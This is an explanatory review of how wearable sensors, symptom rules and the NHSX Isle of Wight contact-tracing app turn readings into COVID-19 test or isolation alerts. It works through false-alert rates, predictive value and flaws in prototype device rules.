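# Wearable sensors, symptom classifiers and automated quarantine: errors, harms and the evidence needed

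## How a symptom reading becomes an isolation notice, and how to count the errors

An automated isolation notice is an instruction to stay at home, sent because a computer system has inferred, without a clinician's examination, that the recipient may be infected. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers, companies and governments built systems that made such inferences from smartwatch readings, symptom questionnaires on phones and records of who had been near whom. Many only informed users or prompted them to take a test. A few issued instructions to stay at home, in some cases with the force of law. In public health practice, isolation keeps people who appear to be infected away from others, while quarantine does the same for people who may have caught the infection from a contact.

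Early warning is of medical interest because people with COVID-19 can pass on the virus before they feel ill. Natarajan, Su and Heneghan (2020), in *Assessment of physiological signs associated with COVID-19 measured using wearable devices*, cite a model in which transmission becomes possible 2.3 days before symptoms start and peaks 0.7 days before. Someone who isolates only when symptoms start has already passed the peak. A device that detected the infection even a day earlier could prevent transmission that symptom checks cannot.

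### From reading to notice

In most systems, a sensor or questionnaire supplies readings, software condenses them into a score, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alert, which leads to some action. Esmaeilpour, Natarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Common Respiratory Infections, Including COVID-19, Using Consumer Wearable Devices*, tested such a system from reading to action on staff of Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. Participants wore a Fitbit watch to bed, which recorded their breathing rate, resting heart rate and two measures of how much the interval between heartbeats varied. The software calculated how far each night's values were from the wearer's usual values, the personal baseline, which took 18 days to establish. A neural network then used the latest five days of data to class the wearer as positive or negative. Wearers classed as positive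 received a message to arrange a laboratory test.

A questionnaire removes some of the steps between a symptom and a notice. *Remote early detection of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a wearable-based algorithm* (Zwiers, Brakenhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes COVID-RED, a Dutch trial. In the trial's control condition, an app advised people to take a test if they entered certain complaints, such as a cough, a fever or a sudden loss of smell. The list of complaints serves as the threshold, and it introduces errors of its own if designers copy it from the most common symptoms of a disease.

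Physiology does not determine the threshold, so somebody has to choose it. Zwiers and colleagues set the threshold for the wearable algorithm in the same trial to favour catching infections over avoiding false alarms, partly because they wanted to find infected people without symptoms.

### What the sensors measure, and why infection changes it

Most wrist devices shine light into the skin and record how the reflection changes as blood pulses past. The pulse gives the heart rate, and small differences in the time between beats give heart rate variability (HRV). Breathing rate comes from the same signal, because the heart speeds up and slows down slightly with each breath. *Measurement of respiratory rate using wearable devices and applications to COVID-19 detection* (Natarajan, Su and colleagues, 2021) estimated it to within about half a breath a minute of sleep-laboratory recordings. Some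 devices also measure skin temperature, including the smart ring used in *Detection of COVID-19 using multimodal data from a wearable device*.

Infection changes these readings in more than one way. *A primary healthcare approach to children with fever* explains that cytokines, signalling proteins released by immune cells, prompt the release of prostaglandin E2 in the brain. This raises the body's temperature set point, metabolism speeds up and fever follows. Heart rate climbs by about 8.5 beats a minute for each degree Celsius that body temperature rises. Inflammation can evidently also raise heart rate without fever. In *Inter-individual variation in objective measure of reactogenicity following COVID-19 vaccination*, a study of smartwatch wearers, resting heart rate rose in the vast majority after each vaccine dose, but in a separate survey only about 9% of people reported fever after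 the first dose and 30% after the second.

HRV falls for a related reason: inflammation weakens the vagus nerve's slowing effect on the heart and strengthens the opposing stress response. The evidence for using it as a detector is thinner than its popularity suggests. *Clinical Evidence of Wearable-Derived Heart Rate Variability for Detecting Systemic Inflammation* (Siswishanto, Nurdiati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies with 2,419 participants. One HRV measure, SDNN, was lower in people with more inflammation in five of six comparisons. Results for another, RMSSD, were mixed and mostly not significant. Ten of the eleven studies used electrical sensors, whereas the Northwell watches relied on RMSSD from an optical sensor. However, Fitbit's own data did show that RMSSD fell on average around the start of COVID-19 symptoms, and that breathing rate changed the most.

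Unlike some other studies, *COVID-19 Early Detection in Doctors and Healthcare Workers (CEDiD) study* reports no significant difference in heart rate or skin temperature between the week before a positive test and the week after. But only eight infected participants had heart-rate data for both weeks, and their readings varied so much within each week that a rise of a few beats per minute would have been hard to detect. The week before the test may also have included days of illness.

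The case for using a personal baseline is much stronger. *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate* found that average resting rates among 92,457 adults ranged from 40 to 109 beats a minute, while the range within one person over time was about a tenth as wide. A fixed limit of 90 would flag some healthy people every day and miss someone whose rate had jumped from 50 to 62.

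### Counting the errors

Five terms describe how well an alert performs.

- Sensitivity: the share of infected people (or infected days) that a system flags. The infected people who get no alert are its missed cases.
- Specificity: the share of uninfected people (or uninfected days) that it leaves unflagged. The remainder get false alerts, so the false-alert rate is 1 minus the specificity.
- Base rate: the share of the monitored people who are infected at the time in question.
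- Positive predictive value (PPV): the share of flagged people who are infected.
- Likelihood ratio: sensitivity divided by the false-alert rate.

Sensitivity and specificity start from people whose infection status is known. The person who receives an alert has the opposite problem, knowing only about the alert. Bayes' rule connects the two: the probability of infection after an alert equals the infected people flagged, divided by everybody flagged. With words in place of the symbols in *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*, the formula is:

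PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a system monitors 100,000 people, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. These are assumed figures, and rather good ones.

| | Base rate 0.5% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people | 500 | 5,000 |
| Infected and flagged | 400 | 4,000 |
| Infected and missed | 100 | 1,000 |
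| Uninfected and flagged | 4,975 | 4,750 |
| PPV | 7.4% | 45.7% |

The two columns show the same system at different base rates. At the lower rate, about 12 uninfected people get an alert for every infected person who does, because there are so many more uninfected people. Even at the higher rate, most alerts are false. The same problem occurs in other fields. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* works through the example of a heart-rhythm test for a group in which 8.4% have the disorder, and about three in four positive results are false.

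The likelihood ratio gives the same result in a form that is easier to reuse where the base rate differs. An alert multiplies the odds of infection by this ratio, which is 0.80 / 0.05, or 16, for the system in the table. At a base rate of 0.5%, the odds are 1 to 199 before an alert and 16 to 199 after it, which is again a probability of 7.4%. An alert with a ratio of 1 carries no information because it leaves the odds unchanged.

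Single symptoms can have likelihood ratios close to 1, the value at which a symptom gives no information about infection. *Diagnostic accuracy of symptoms as a diagnostic tool for SARS-CoV 2 infection*, a study of 2,173 patients, reported ratios of 1.92 for fever, 1.50 for cough and 1.02 for painful swallowing. Fever still had a PPV of 69% because more than half of the patients were infected. In a population with a base rate of 0.5%, the same ratio would give a PPV of about 1%. The real figure would probably be somewhat higher, since 28% of the uninfected patients in the study had a fever, far more than one would expect among the general public.

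Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. When Natarajan and colleagues set their 2020 Fitbit classifier to a specificity of 99%, it flagged 26% of days in the first week of symptoms. At 95% it flagged 44%, and at 90% it flagged 51%. The likelihood ratio fell from about 26 to 9 to 5, so each alert became weaker evidence of illness. On the day before symptoms, when a warning would be most useful, the three settings flagged only 7%, 15% and 21% of the people who were about to fall ill, with likelihood ratios of roughly 7, 3 and 2.

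They also estimated the PPV for New York State in mid-April 2020, near the height of its first wave. They used an antibody survey to scale up confirmed cases, which gave a base rate of 0.65% and a PPV of 14.55% at the strictest setting, or about one correct alert in seven. This PPV is probably too low, because the 0.65% counts only one day's new infections. People stay ill for several days, so the share who were ill on a given day must have been higher.

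### Two population figures that are easy to confuse

The share of infected people who have a fever is easy to confuse with the share of people with a fever who are infected, but the two can differ by a factor of a hundred. *Predictive symptoms for COVID-19 in the community* (Elliott, Whitaker and colleagues, 2021) analysed swabs from more than a million people invited at random to take part in REACT-1, a large English survey. Between June and December 2020, an average of 0.46% were infected. Of those infected, 36.9% had at least one of 26 symptoms in the week before the swab, but only 1.4% of people with at least one symptom were infected.

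The first of these numbers is the base rate. The second is the share of patients who have symptoms, which is also the sensitivity of a rule that flags anyone with a symptom. Only the third, the PPV, is the probability that a person with a symptom such as a runny nose is infected. In January 2021 the base rate was about three times as high, at 1.36%, and the PPV of any symptom rose to 4.9%.

The share of patients who have a given symptom also depends on how researchers found the patients. In REACT-1, most infected people reported no symptoms in the preceding week. In the Fitbit survey, which drew on users who had sought or been offered a test, only about 12% of those with COVID-19 had no symptoms. A designer who took the Fitbit group as typical would expect a symptom rule to catch far more infections than it could.

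### Checking every day

Unlike a laboratory test, which is done once, a watch produces a result every morning, and each result could be a false alert. With a daily specificity of 98%, the probability that an uninfected wearer gets no false alerts in 30 days is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so about 45% of uninfected wearers get at least one. At a daily specificity of 95%, that share rises to 79%.

This calculation assumes that false alerts on different days are independent, but in practice they are not. Stress, poor sleep, alcohol and hard exercise can all raise heart rate, and they can continue for several days. The resulting clusters leave the average number of false-alert days unchanged, at 0.6 per wearer per month in the example, but concentrate them on fewer people. If false alerts came in runs of three days, roughly 18% of wearers would have one in a month, not 45%.

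Natarajan and colleagues tested whether positive days cluster in 300 wearers who had reported no symptoms and no tests. Of the runs of positive days, 60.6% lasted a single day, compared with 92.3% when the researchers scattered the same alerts at random. Some of the longer runs may have been unnoticed mild illness, and the classifier also uses a five-day window, so results for neighbouring days share data. Alavi, Bogu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data*, found something similar with a different algorithm. Among people who had tested negative, the runs of alerts that they annotated lasted 3.5 days on average.

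False alerts also fall unevenly between people. The median wearer in the Fitbit sample had a positive result on 2.8% of days, but for one wearer in ten the figure was 9.4% or more. At Northwell, 470 wearers received 602 false alerts between them. If those alerts had been scattered at random, about 130 people would have had none, but 172 had none and one person had eight. The true clustering was probably stronger, because the system withheld further alerts for five days after each one.

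In COVID-RED, the symptom-only rule had a specificity of 93–97% when Zwiers and colleagues counted days, and 65–66% when they counted people over three months. If the days had been independent, even a daily specificity of 97% would have left only about 6% of uninfected participants without an alert after 90 days. The comparison is rough because the daily figures come from 7 to 21 participants. The wearable algorithm had a daily specificity of 38–50% and a three-month specificity of 0.8–4.2%, so almost every uninfected participant got at least one alert. A published specificity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to days or to people, and over what period.

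### From information to order

The harm from a false alert depends on what the alert leads to. The mildest alerts only give the wearer information. The smartwatch system that Alavi and colleagues ran at Stanford University showed wearers a red or green mark for each day, and the study's ethics approval did not allow it to recommend testing or isolation. COVID-RED went further and advised participants to take a test. Northwell instructed participants to get tested, and staff followed up for as long as seven days, but 23% of alerts still led to no test. Advice to stay at home is more burdensome than an instruction to test, and an enforceable order, such as the quarantine orders that Israel sent by text message, is the most burdensome.

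A confirmatory test between the alert and the restriction can greatly reduce the number of uninfected people confined. In the example with a base rate of 0.5%, a ten-day order for all 5,375 people flagged would confine uninfected people for a total of 49,750 days and infected people for 4,000. How to weigh those days against the infections prevented is partly a question of values. Suppose instead that everyone flagged first takes a test that detects 90% of infections and clears 99% of uninfected people, and that its errors are independent of the alert's. About 360 infected and 50 uninfected people would then test positive, a PPV of 88%. However, the test would miss 40 infected people whom the alert had flagged, and infections could spread while people wait for results.

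England's testing rules in 2020 and 2021 followed this second pattern: certain symptoms made a person eligible for a laboratory test, and those who tested positive had to isolate. Elliott and colleagues noted that even this system depends on people reporting their symptoms. They warned that without financial and other support for those who must isolate, people in poorer areas might become less willing to report symptoms or come forward for a test.

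## Prototype wearables that apply fixed symptom rules

The simplest way to turn sensor readings into a decision is to compare each one with a fixed limit. During the pandemic, several engineering groups built low-cost devices that work this way. *An IoT Framework for Screening of COVID-19 Using Real-Time Data* (Mukhtar, Rubaiee and colleagues, 2021) describes one in enough detail for a reader to work through its decisions by hand. IoT stands for "Internet of Things", the practice of connecting sensors and other devices to a network.

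A person who may have COVID-19 collects the device from a designated place and puts it on while a health worker gives directions from a distance. One part fits around the arm and the other sits near the neck. They measure heart rate, temperature, vibrations from coughing, and blood oxygen saturation (SpO2), the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. The readings go over Wi-Fi to a cloud server, and after at least two minutes a phone app displays the result. The device has no sensors for shortness of breath, headache or existing illnesses such as diabetes, so the wearer has to answer questions about them.

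The device puts the wearer in one of four classes but does not issue stay-at-home orders. The designers expected health workers and authorities to act on the result.

### The rules, applied to six invented people

These are the published rules in full:

| | Class 0: no symptoms | Class 1: mild | Class 2: moderate | Class 3: serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen | 95% or more | 95% or more | 93–94% | 92% or less |
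| Coughs per minute | None | 5 or fewer | 5 to under 30 | 30 or more |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 100 or less | 100 or less | Over 100 | Over 120 |
| Temperature | 37.2 °C or less | 36–38 °C | 38 °C or more | Over 38 °C |
| Other conditions | No headache or pains; no existing illness | No shortness of breath; no existing illness | None stated | Existing illness |

According to the article, a person's class depends on "the conditions stated in each class". The natural reading is that all the conditions for a class must hold. On that reading, the rules give some odd results:

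| Invented person | Oxygen | Coughs per minute | Heart rate | Temperature | Classes that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 98% | 0 | 70 | 36.7 °C | 0 and 1 |
| Infected, no symptoms | 97% | 0 | 72 | 36.8 °C | 0 and 1 |
| Infected, feverish | 97% | 2 | 95 | 38.5 °C | None |
| Healthy, with diabetes | 98% | 0 | 70 | 36.7 °C | None |
| Infected, short of breath | 88% | 10 | 115 | 37.6 °C | None |
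| Influenza, not COVID-19 | 94% | 8 | 110 | 39.2 °C | 2 |

The healthy adult fits two classes because zero coughs is also "5 or fewer" and 36.7 °C lies between 36 and 38. The software would have to check class 0 first to avoid telling nearly every healthy person that they had mild symptoms. The infected person without symptoms gets the same result as the healthy adult, and adjusting the limits could not change that because their readings are practically the same.

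A temperature of 38.5 °C is too high for classes 0 and 1, and an oxygen level of 97% is too high for classes 2 and 3. The feverish person therefore fits no class, despite having one of the most familiar presentations of COVID-19. The person with diabetes also fits no class, because the diabetes rules out classes 0 and 1 and the normal readings rule out classes 2 and 3.

The breathless person is in the most danger. An oxygen level of 88% calls for urgent medical attention, but class 3 also requires a fever, a very fast pulse, an existing illness and a cough every two seconds. The fever requirement alone would exclude many of the sickest patients. *Association of Clinical and Immunological Characteristics With Disease Severity and Outcomes*, a study of 211 patients in Wuhan, found that only 45.8% of the critically ill had a fever after admission.

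If the rules are instead read as requiring only one of the conditions, the healthy person with diabetes would qualify for both class 3, because of the diabetes, and class 0, because of a normal pulse. The working software may resolve such conflicts, but the article does not explain how.

Requiring several signs at once also works against the designers' aim, which is for screening to have high sensitivity and for a later diagnosis to provide specificity. Suppose that each of the four measured signs in class 2 appeared in half of all ill people, independently of the others. Only one ill person in 16 would have all four signs, whereas 15 in 16 would have at least one. The difference would be smaller in practice because signs of illness tend to occur together. Flagging anyone with at least one sign would catch more infections but also produce more false alerts.

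### Where the limits came from

Mukhtar and colleagues took their rules from the research literature and from two infectious-disease specialists, who considered blood oxygen the key sign. The article reports their advice for two situations. A person with oxygen above 95% and a normal temperature counts as negative and should not go to a COVID-19 centre. A person with oxygen of 93–94% and a temperature above 38 °C should take a test. Neither the advice nor the four classes cover a high temperature with normal oxygen. The first piece of advice also makes a missed case worse, because an infected person without symptoms would be told to stay away from the centre that could detect the infection.

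The limits for coughing have a weaker basis. The sensor registers vibration, and the designers set the level that counts as a cough after testing "only a few subjects". They expected to revise that level after testing people of different ages, sexes and medical histories.

The two-minute measuring time is also too short to detect an occasional cough reliably. Someone who coughs ten times an hour coughs on average once every six minutes. If the coughs came at random, the probability of recording none in two minutes would be e^(−1/3), or about 72%. Coughs usually come in bouts, which makes an empty two minutes even more likely. Most people with an occasional cough would therefore count as having none.

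The designers lacked the data to test the device's performance, so they left that to future work. They reported that the device could tell coughing from not coughing, and they had begun model-based testing, which checks a system against a formal description of how it should behave. Such a check might well find the people who fit no class, but it cannot establish how many infected and how many uninfected people the rules would flag. That requires people to wear the device and take a laboratory test, so the device's sensitivity and specificity are unknown.

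### Similar designs that involve quarantine

*IoT based wearable device to monitor the signs of quarantined remote patients* (Al Bassam, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) describes a bracelet for people already in quarantine as potentially infected. It measures skin temperature, heart rate and blood oxygen, counts coughs through a microphone and sends the wearer's location to the authorities. The system labels a wearer "active potential infection, not tested" using three limits: a temperature above 38 °C, oxygen below 94% and more than 10 coughs. The article does not specify whether a wearer must cross one limit or all three. Elsewhere it gives 37.5 °C as the temperature above which infection is possible, so a wearer at 37.8 °C would exceed one temperature limit but not the other.

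The team could not expose themselves to COVID-19 patients, so they tested the temperature alert with an external heat source, which showed that the sensor and software responded to warmth. The cough detector was 97.5% accurate at distinguishing coughs from noises such as music, conversation and air conditioning. It would count a cough from asthma the same as one from COVID-19. The article also mentions demonstrations with hospital patients but gives no error rates for infection.

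The team tested the location alarm more directly, at seven distances from 30 metres to 5 kilometres outside the permitted area, and it worked every time. One stated purpose of the alarm is to warn people nearby that "such a case is close to them", although the wearer may never have been tested for infection. An uninfected wearer who went out would therefore be identified to strangers as a case. Al Bassam and colleagues also suggested the device for airport passengers. Few of them would normally be infected, so most alerts would probably be false.

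Other groups replaced hand-written rules with machine learning but kept the link between symptoms and quarantine. Otoom and colleagues proposed such a framework in 2020. *IoT-Based COVID-19 Diagnosing and Monitoring Systems*, a 2022 survey by Anjum, Alibakhshikenari and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same system. It was meant to combine symptoms from wearable sensors with a person's travel and contacts, and its developers trained eight algorithms on 14,251 confirmed cases from a public research collection. If the data included only confirmed cases, they could not be used to calculate a false-alert rate.

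Later versions of the idea reported high accuracy, but not on data from wearables. Deebak and Al-Turjman (2023), in *EEI-IoT*, proposed sensors that would feed a prediction model and an isolation or quarantine centre. They tested the model on laboratory results from a hospital in São Paulo. After they removed measurements with too many missing values, about 600 of 5,644 patients remained, and their best model reached an accuracy of about 98.3%. They also created synthetic patients to balance the groups. They list this step before the split into training and test data, so the test set may have contained records very similar to those in the training set. In any case, a result from hospital laboratory values cannot show how well a thermometer and a cough sensor would detect infection.

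*IoMT based smart healthcare system to control outbreaks of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Almujally, Aljrees and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar arrangement of sensors, quarantine centres, a data warehouse and doctors. Its model predicted the severity of illness with 92.2% accuracy on a public dataset of 316,800 records. The dataset's creator, iamhungundji, explains in *COVID-19 Symptoms Checker* that the records are all the possible combinations of a list of labels, such as age group, symptoms, country and severity, so they do not represent actual patients.

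In a table like this, every set of symptoms appears equally often with every level of severity. Almujally and colleagues mention 79,200 records with a given severity, exactly a quarter of the total, which matches the four levels they list. The symptoms therefore contain no information about severity, and a model that used only the symptoms and the other personal details should do no better than chance. The 92.2% must come from something else, perhaps the way the researchers coded the severity labels, so it is not evidence about COVID-19.

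Accuracy, the share of all people classified correctly, would be a poor guide even with better data. At a base rate of 0.5%, a system that never flagged anyone would be 99.5% accurate.

### Fever among patients and COVID-19 among people with fever

Designers chose fever and cough because most known patients had them. Al Bassam and colleagues cite rates of 90% or more for fever and 75% for cough. The WHO-China Joint Mission (2020), a group of experts who studied the first outbreak, reported similar rates. Among 55,924 laboratory-confirmed cases, 87.9% had a fever, 67.7% a dry cough and 18.6% shortness of breath.

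These percentages are shares of patients, not the probability that a feverish person is infected. Mukhtar and colleagues nevertheless hypothesise that a few symptoms can suggest a high probability of COVID-19. That probability also depends on the base rate and on how common the symptoms are among uninfected people, and a study of patients alone cannot measure either.

In a town of 100,000 people with a COVID-19 base rate of 0.5%, 500 people would be infected. If 88% of them had a fever, and 2% of the uninfected had one for other reasons, 440 infected and 1,990 uninfected people would have a fever, so the PPV of fever would be 18%. During an influenza outbreak, the share of uninfected people with a fever might rise to 5%. The PPV would then fall to 8%, even with the same number of COVID-19 infections and the same share of them causing fever.

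Mukhtar and colleagues describe fever as rare in ordinary influenza, but later in the same passage they list a sudden fever of 39–40 °C among its main symptoms. The Joint Mission more cautiously called the signs of COVID-19 "non-specific".

The 88% is also a poor estimate of the share of infected people whom a temperature limit would catch, partly because of timing. *Clinical Characteristics of Coronavirus Disease 2019 in China* (Guan, Ni and colleagues, 2020) covered 1,099 confirmed patients from 552 hospitals. Only 44% had a fever on admission, but 89% had one at some point during their stay, as the trade publication McKnight's reported at the time. It also quoted Guan's warning that surveillance focused on fever could miss patients. For a device that takes one reading, the 44% is much more relevant than the 89%. In the example above, a sensitivity of 44% would halve the number of infected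 people flagged and reduce the PPV from 18% to 10%.

Smaller studies also found that fever was less common on admission than earlier in the illness. In *Critically Ill vs. Non-Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia*, 98.4% of the 63 patients had a fever when they fell ill, but a quarter had a normal temperature on admission. The difference was larger in *Clinical characteristics on admission predict in-hospital fatal outcome in patients aged ≥75*, where 64.5% of the 141 patients reported having had a fever since the illness began and 11.3% had one on arrival. These patients had been ill for a median of ten days, so the 11.3% figure is not a good guide to the first days of infection, when isolation would matter most.

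The definition of fever also matters. Both prototypes use a limit of 38 °C, while some hospital studies count anything from 37.3 °C as fever. *A retrospective study of the clinical diagnosis and treatment of 158 cases* reports fever in 76.6% of patients, but only 55 of the 158 (35%) had temperatures above 38 °C. A designer who combined the 76.6% figure with a 38 °C limit would expect the rule to catch more than twice as many patients as it actually would.

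Another reason is that people with symptoms are more likely to be tested. Suppose that 40% of infected people have a fever, and that doctors test half of those with a fever but only 5% of those without. Out of 1,000 infected people, the doctors would confirm 200 with a fever and 30 without. Fever would then appear in 87% of confirmed cases, more than double its true frequency. These testing rates are invented, but hospital figures can be distorted in this way wherever people are tested mainly because they feel ill. *Monitoring and Management of Home-Quarantined Patients With COVID-19* found symptoms to be less common among 48 patients with milder illness, of whom 58% had a fever at first and 33% a cough. Even these patients had come to a clinic, unlike the random sample in REACT-1, where most infected people had reported no symptoms. Later studies measured how well symptom lists work in the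 community.

In *COVID-19 mapper reveals symptom variation between countries and health status*, Brogan reports on Imperial College London research covering 190 countries. The frequency of cough, fever and loss of smell differed between countries, and between people with and without conditions such as asthma and diabetes. Limits derived from patients in Wuhan may therefore perform differently elsewhere, even if they are accurate for Wuhan.

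### One limit for everybody

Fixed rules also interpret a given reading the same way for every wearer, but resting heart rates differ too much between people for that to be reliable. Even a clear fever may not raise a wearer's heart rate to the limit of 100 beats per minute. At 8.5 beats per minute for each degree, a rise in temperature from 36.6 to 38.5 °C adds about 16. A wearer with a usual rate of 60 would reach 76, which still satisfies the heart-rate condition for class 0. Only someone whose usual rate was above 84 would pass 100.

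Normal body temperature also varies between people and over the day. Obermeyer and colleagues documented the variation between people in the BMJ in 2017, using records of patients without signs of infection. A person who is normally at 36.0 °C could warm by more than a degree and still be within the 37.2 °C limit for class 0, while someone normally at 37.1 °C could exceed it after a brisk walk. Comparing readings with a personal baseline, as the smartwatch systems do, avoids much of this problem, but it requires days or weeks of earlier readings, which a device worn for two minutes and handed back does not have.

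Blood oxygen has a narrower normal range, and the classes divide it into very small steps. Al Bassam and colleagues give an error of 3% for their oxygen sensor. If the related chip in the arm-and-neck device has a similar error, a true value of 95% could appear as about 92% to 98%. That range includes levels from all four classes, so sensor error alone could make a healthy wearer look seriously ill on this measure.

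### The case for simple rules

Machine learning needs many examples, so Mukhtar and colleagues argued that rules are preferable where data are scarce or absent. Laboratory results could take up to 48 hours, and remote areas had few medical staff. Their sensors cost a few dollars each, and health workers could use the device without touching a patient.

Rules are also easy to inspect. Anyone who reads the table can see the gaps in the four classes, and a programmer could close most of them in an afternoon. Similar faults in a neural network might go unnoticed for much longer. Mukhtar and colleagues emphasised that designers can revise rules as medical knowledge changes, which was an advantage with a new disease.

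However, even if a rule can be revised, its designer has no basis for raising or lowering a limit without knowing how many uninfected people exceed it. Scarce data had also become a weaker justification by April 2021, when the article on the arm-and-neck device appeared. Natarajan and colleagues had published error rates for their Fitbit classifier in 2020, and large community surveys had begun to show how common symptoms were among people without the virus.

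Simple limits make more sense for monitoring people already known to be infected, a use Mukhtar and colleagues also had in mind. The base rate is then 100%, and the question is whether someone is getting worse. A low oxygen reading can be a reason to call a doctor, and a false alert may lead to no more than a phone call. Fever alone would be a crude signal even for this purpose. Of the 48 home-quarantined patients, six were later hospitalized, and all six had a fever, but so did many of those who recovered at home.

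## Britain's contact-tracing app and alerts triggered by reported symptoms

In May 2020, the British government tested a contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight that could send alerts based on reported symptoms. The app, built by the health service's digital unit, NHSX, used Bluetooth to record which other phones running it had been nearby, and for how long. If a user reported symptoms, the app could alert the people it had recorded before anyone had taken a test. One person reporting a cough could therefore trigger alerts to several people who felt well.

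The trial took place on the Isle of Wight, which has about 140,000 residents and lies off the south coast of England. Health and council workers could install the app from 5 May and everyone else from 7 May. The BBC report *Coronavirus*, published ten days into the trial, described an early, simple version of the app. It asked users who felt unwell about only two symptoms, a high temperature and a continuous cough, and could direct them to a call centre to order a test.

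### What the alerts told people to do

The alerts on the Isle of Wight were milder than the instructions to isolate that critics feared would follow false reports. A member of the app team told the BBC that the alerts warned contacts to be "super careful" and to look out for symptoms. Ian Levy, technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, described the planned message shortly before the launch in *High level privacy and security design for NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (2020). It would tell people that they might have been close enough to someone with symptoms to be at risk, and would point them to existing NHS guidance.

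The designers clearly planned for later versions to do more. Levy's discussion of misuse assumes that alerted contacts would stay at home, and health officials had suggested that contacts would get the all-clear or be told to isolate, depending on the test result of the person who had reported symptoms. However, the trial version had no way to enter a test result, so contacts who received a warning were, in the BBC's words, "left in limbo".

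### The case for not waiting for a test

In *Effective Configurations of a Digital Contact Tracing App*, a report to NHSX, Hinch, Probert and colleagues (2020) argued for alerts triggered by reported symptoms. They estimated that half of all transmission happened before the infected person had symptoms. If so, the epidemic would keep growing even if everyone isolated as soon as they felt ill. To stop it, some people without symptoms would also have to stay at home, including some who were uninfected, because nobody could tell which of them were infected. The alternative was a lockdown, which confined nearly everybody.

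The team simulated a city of a million people who met at home, at work and at random. In the main scenarios, 80% of smartphone owners, or 56% of the population, used the app, and people over 70 continued to shield at home. Everyone who received an alert went into quarantine, and each day 2% of them stopped quarantining.

| | What triggers alerts | Who stays at home | Early release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
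| 1 | No app | People with symptoms and their households | None | Epidemic returns |
| 2 | Reported symptoms | Also their contacts | None | Control only if the epidemic grows relatively slowly |
| 3 | Reported symptoms | Also the contacts' households | None | Control even with fast growth, but the most people in quarantine |
| 4 | Reported symptoms | As in 3 | If nobody in the group has symptoms after 5 days | Up to 10 million fewer people in quarantine |
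| 5 | Reported symptoms | As in 3 | If the first person tests negative | Largest reduction in quarantine |
| 6 | Positive test | As in 3 | None | More infections and deaths than in 5 |

Option 6 waits for a test result before notifying contacts. Hinch and colleagues assumed that the result took only 24 hours, which was extremely fast for the time, but the delay still led to more deaths in the simulation. Their earlier work had suggested that a delay of even half a day could determine whether an epidemic came under control. Option 5 notifies contacts before the result arrives and uses the test to release people from quarantine. It would have needed about 100,000 tests a day across the UK.

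They also assumed that 0.05%, 0.2% or 0.5% of users would report symptoms each day for reasons unrelated to COVID-19, such as another infection, a mistake or a prank. In a country of 65 million people with 56% uptake, 0.2% is about 73,000 false reports a day. At that rate, option 3 only halved the number of people in quarantine compared with a lockdown.

This argument was reasonable for a country that could not yet test most people with symptoms, but it relied on features that the app on the Isle of Wight lacked. In the simulation, alerts prevented infections by telling contacts to quarantine, and option 5 limited unnecessary quarantine by releasing them after a negative test. The Isle of Wight app gave contacts no instruction to quarantine and did not release them after a negative test.

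### How the app scored a contact

The app did not alert everyone who had been near a person with symptoms. It gave each contact a score, and only people whose total reached a threshold received an alert. Briers, Charalambides and Holmes (2020), in *Risk scoring calculation for the current NHSx contact tracing app*, published the formula. Leaving aside two factors for the person reporting and the setting, it is:

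score = minutes of contact × distance factor × infectiousness factor

The distance factor is 1 up to one metre and 1/d² beyond that, where d is the distance in metres, so it falls to a quarter at two metres. The infectiousness factor is exp(−½((t + 0.3)/2.75)²), where t is the number of days from the start of symptoms to the contact. This bell curve peaks about seven hours before symptoms start. The system added up a person's scores from all contacts, including those with different people who had reported symptoms.

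The threshold was 1.83, which was meant to match the official definition of a close contact: 15 minutes at two metres. But a match is only possible for one value of t, and the designers chose three days from the start of symptoms. The arithmetic works for three days after: 15 × 0.25 × 0.487 is 1.83. At other times, the same threshold gives different limits:

| Time of contact | Minutes needed at 1 metre | At 2 metres | At 4 metres |
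|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days before symptoms | 7.9 | 32 | 126 |
| 3 days before | 3.0 | 12 | 47 |
| Day symptoms start | 1.8 | 7.4 | 29 |
| 3 days after | 3.8 | 15 | 60 |

On the day someone's symptoms started, spending less than two minutes one metre away from them was enough to trigger an alert. That was about twice as strict as the "15 minutes at two metres" rule on which it was based. This makes sense if people are most infectious that day, but few users would have guessed it. The app estimated distance from Bluetooth signal strength, and an estimate of one metre when the true distance was two quadrupled the score.

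A more serious gap was that the score left out the probability that the person reporting symptoms was infected. It measured only how much exposure a contact had to that person. The formula had a weight for characteristics such as the severity of symptoms, but Briers and colleagues set it to 1 for everyone, so a slight cough counted as much as a high fever. The University of Oxford's *The UK prepares for national launch of COVID-19 digital contact tracing app* (2020) presented the scoring as protection against unnecessary alerts. It could prevent alerts about brief or distant contacts, but not alerts triggered by someone who had only a cold.

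Briers and colleagues acknowledged that the score had no clear meaning as a probability, and that people would follow the advice for 14 days even if their risk had fallen long before the end. They proposed that when someone who had reported symptoms tested negative, the app should remove that person's contribution to their contacts' scores and release any contact whose remaining score fell below the threshold. They also said the false-positive rate still needed study.

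### False reports and the design's replies

In The Independent's *Coronavirus*, an article from the week the trial began, the digital-rights lecturer Michael Veale objected that users could deliberately put others into quarantine. A child who wanted a day off school could report symptoms from a parent's phone. People who mistakenly believed they had COVID-19 would also set off alerts, and recipients who discovered that a warning was false might ignore the next one. A family doctor on the island told the BBC that people might lie about their symptoms if the app made it slightly easier to get a test.

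Levy had anticipated some of this. In one attack he described, a person with radio equipment outside a hospital collects the signals of everyone inside, invents contacts with them and then reports symptoms. Because the contact records went to a central server, software could look for unusual patterns and staff could check large batches of alerts before release. Levy conceded that the system could not control a single malicious user with an ordinary phone without breaking its privacy promises, but called the impact "localised and minimal". Veale argued that a malicious report made in the normal way looks exactly like an honest one.

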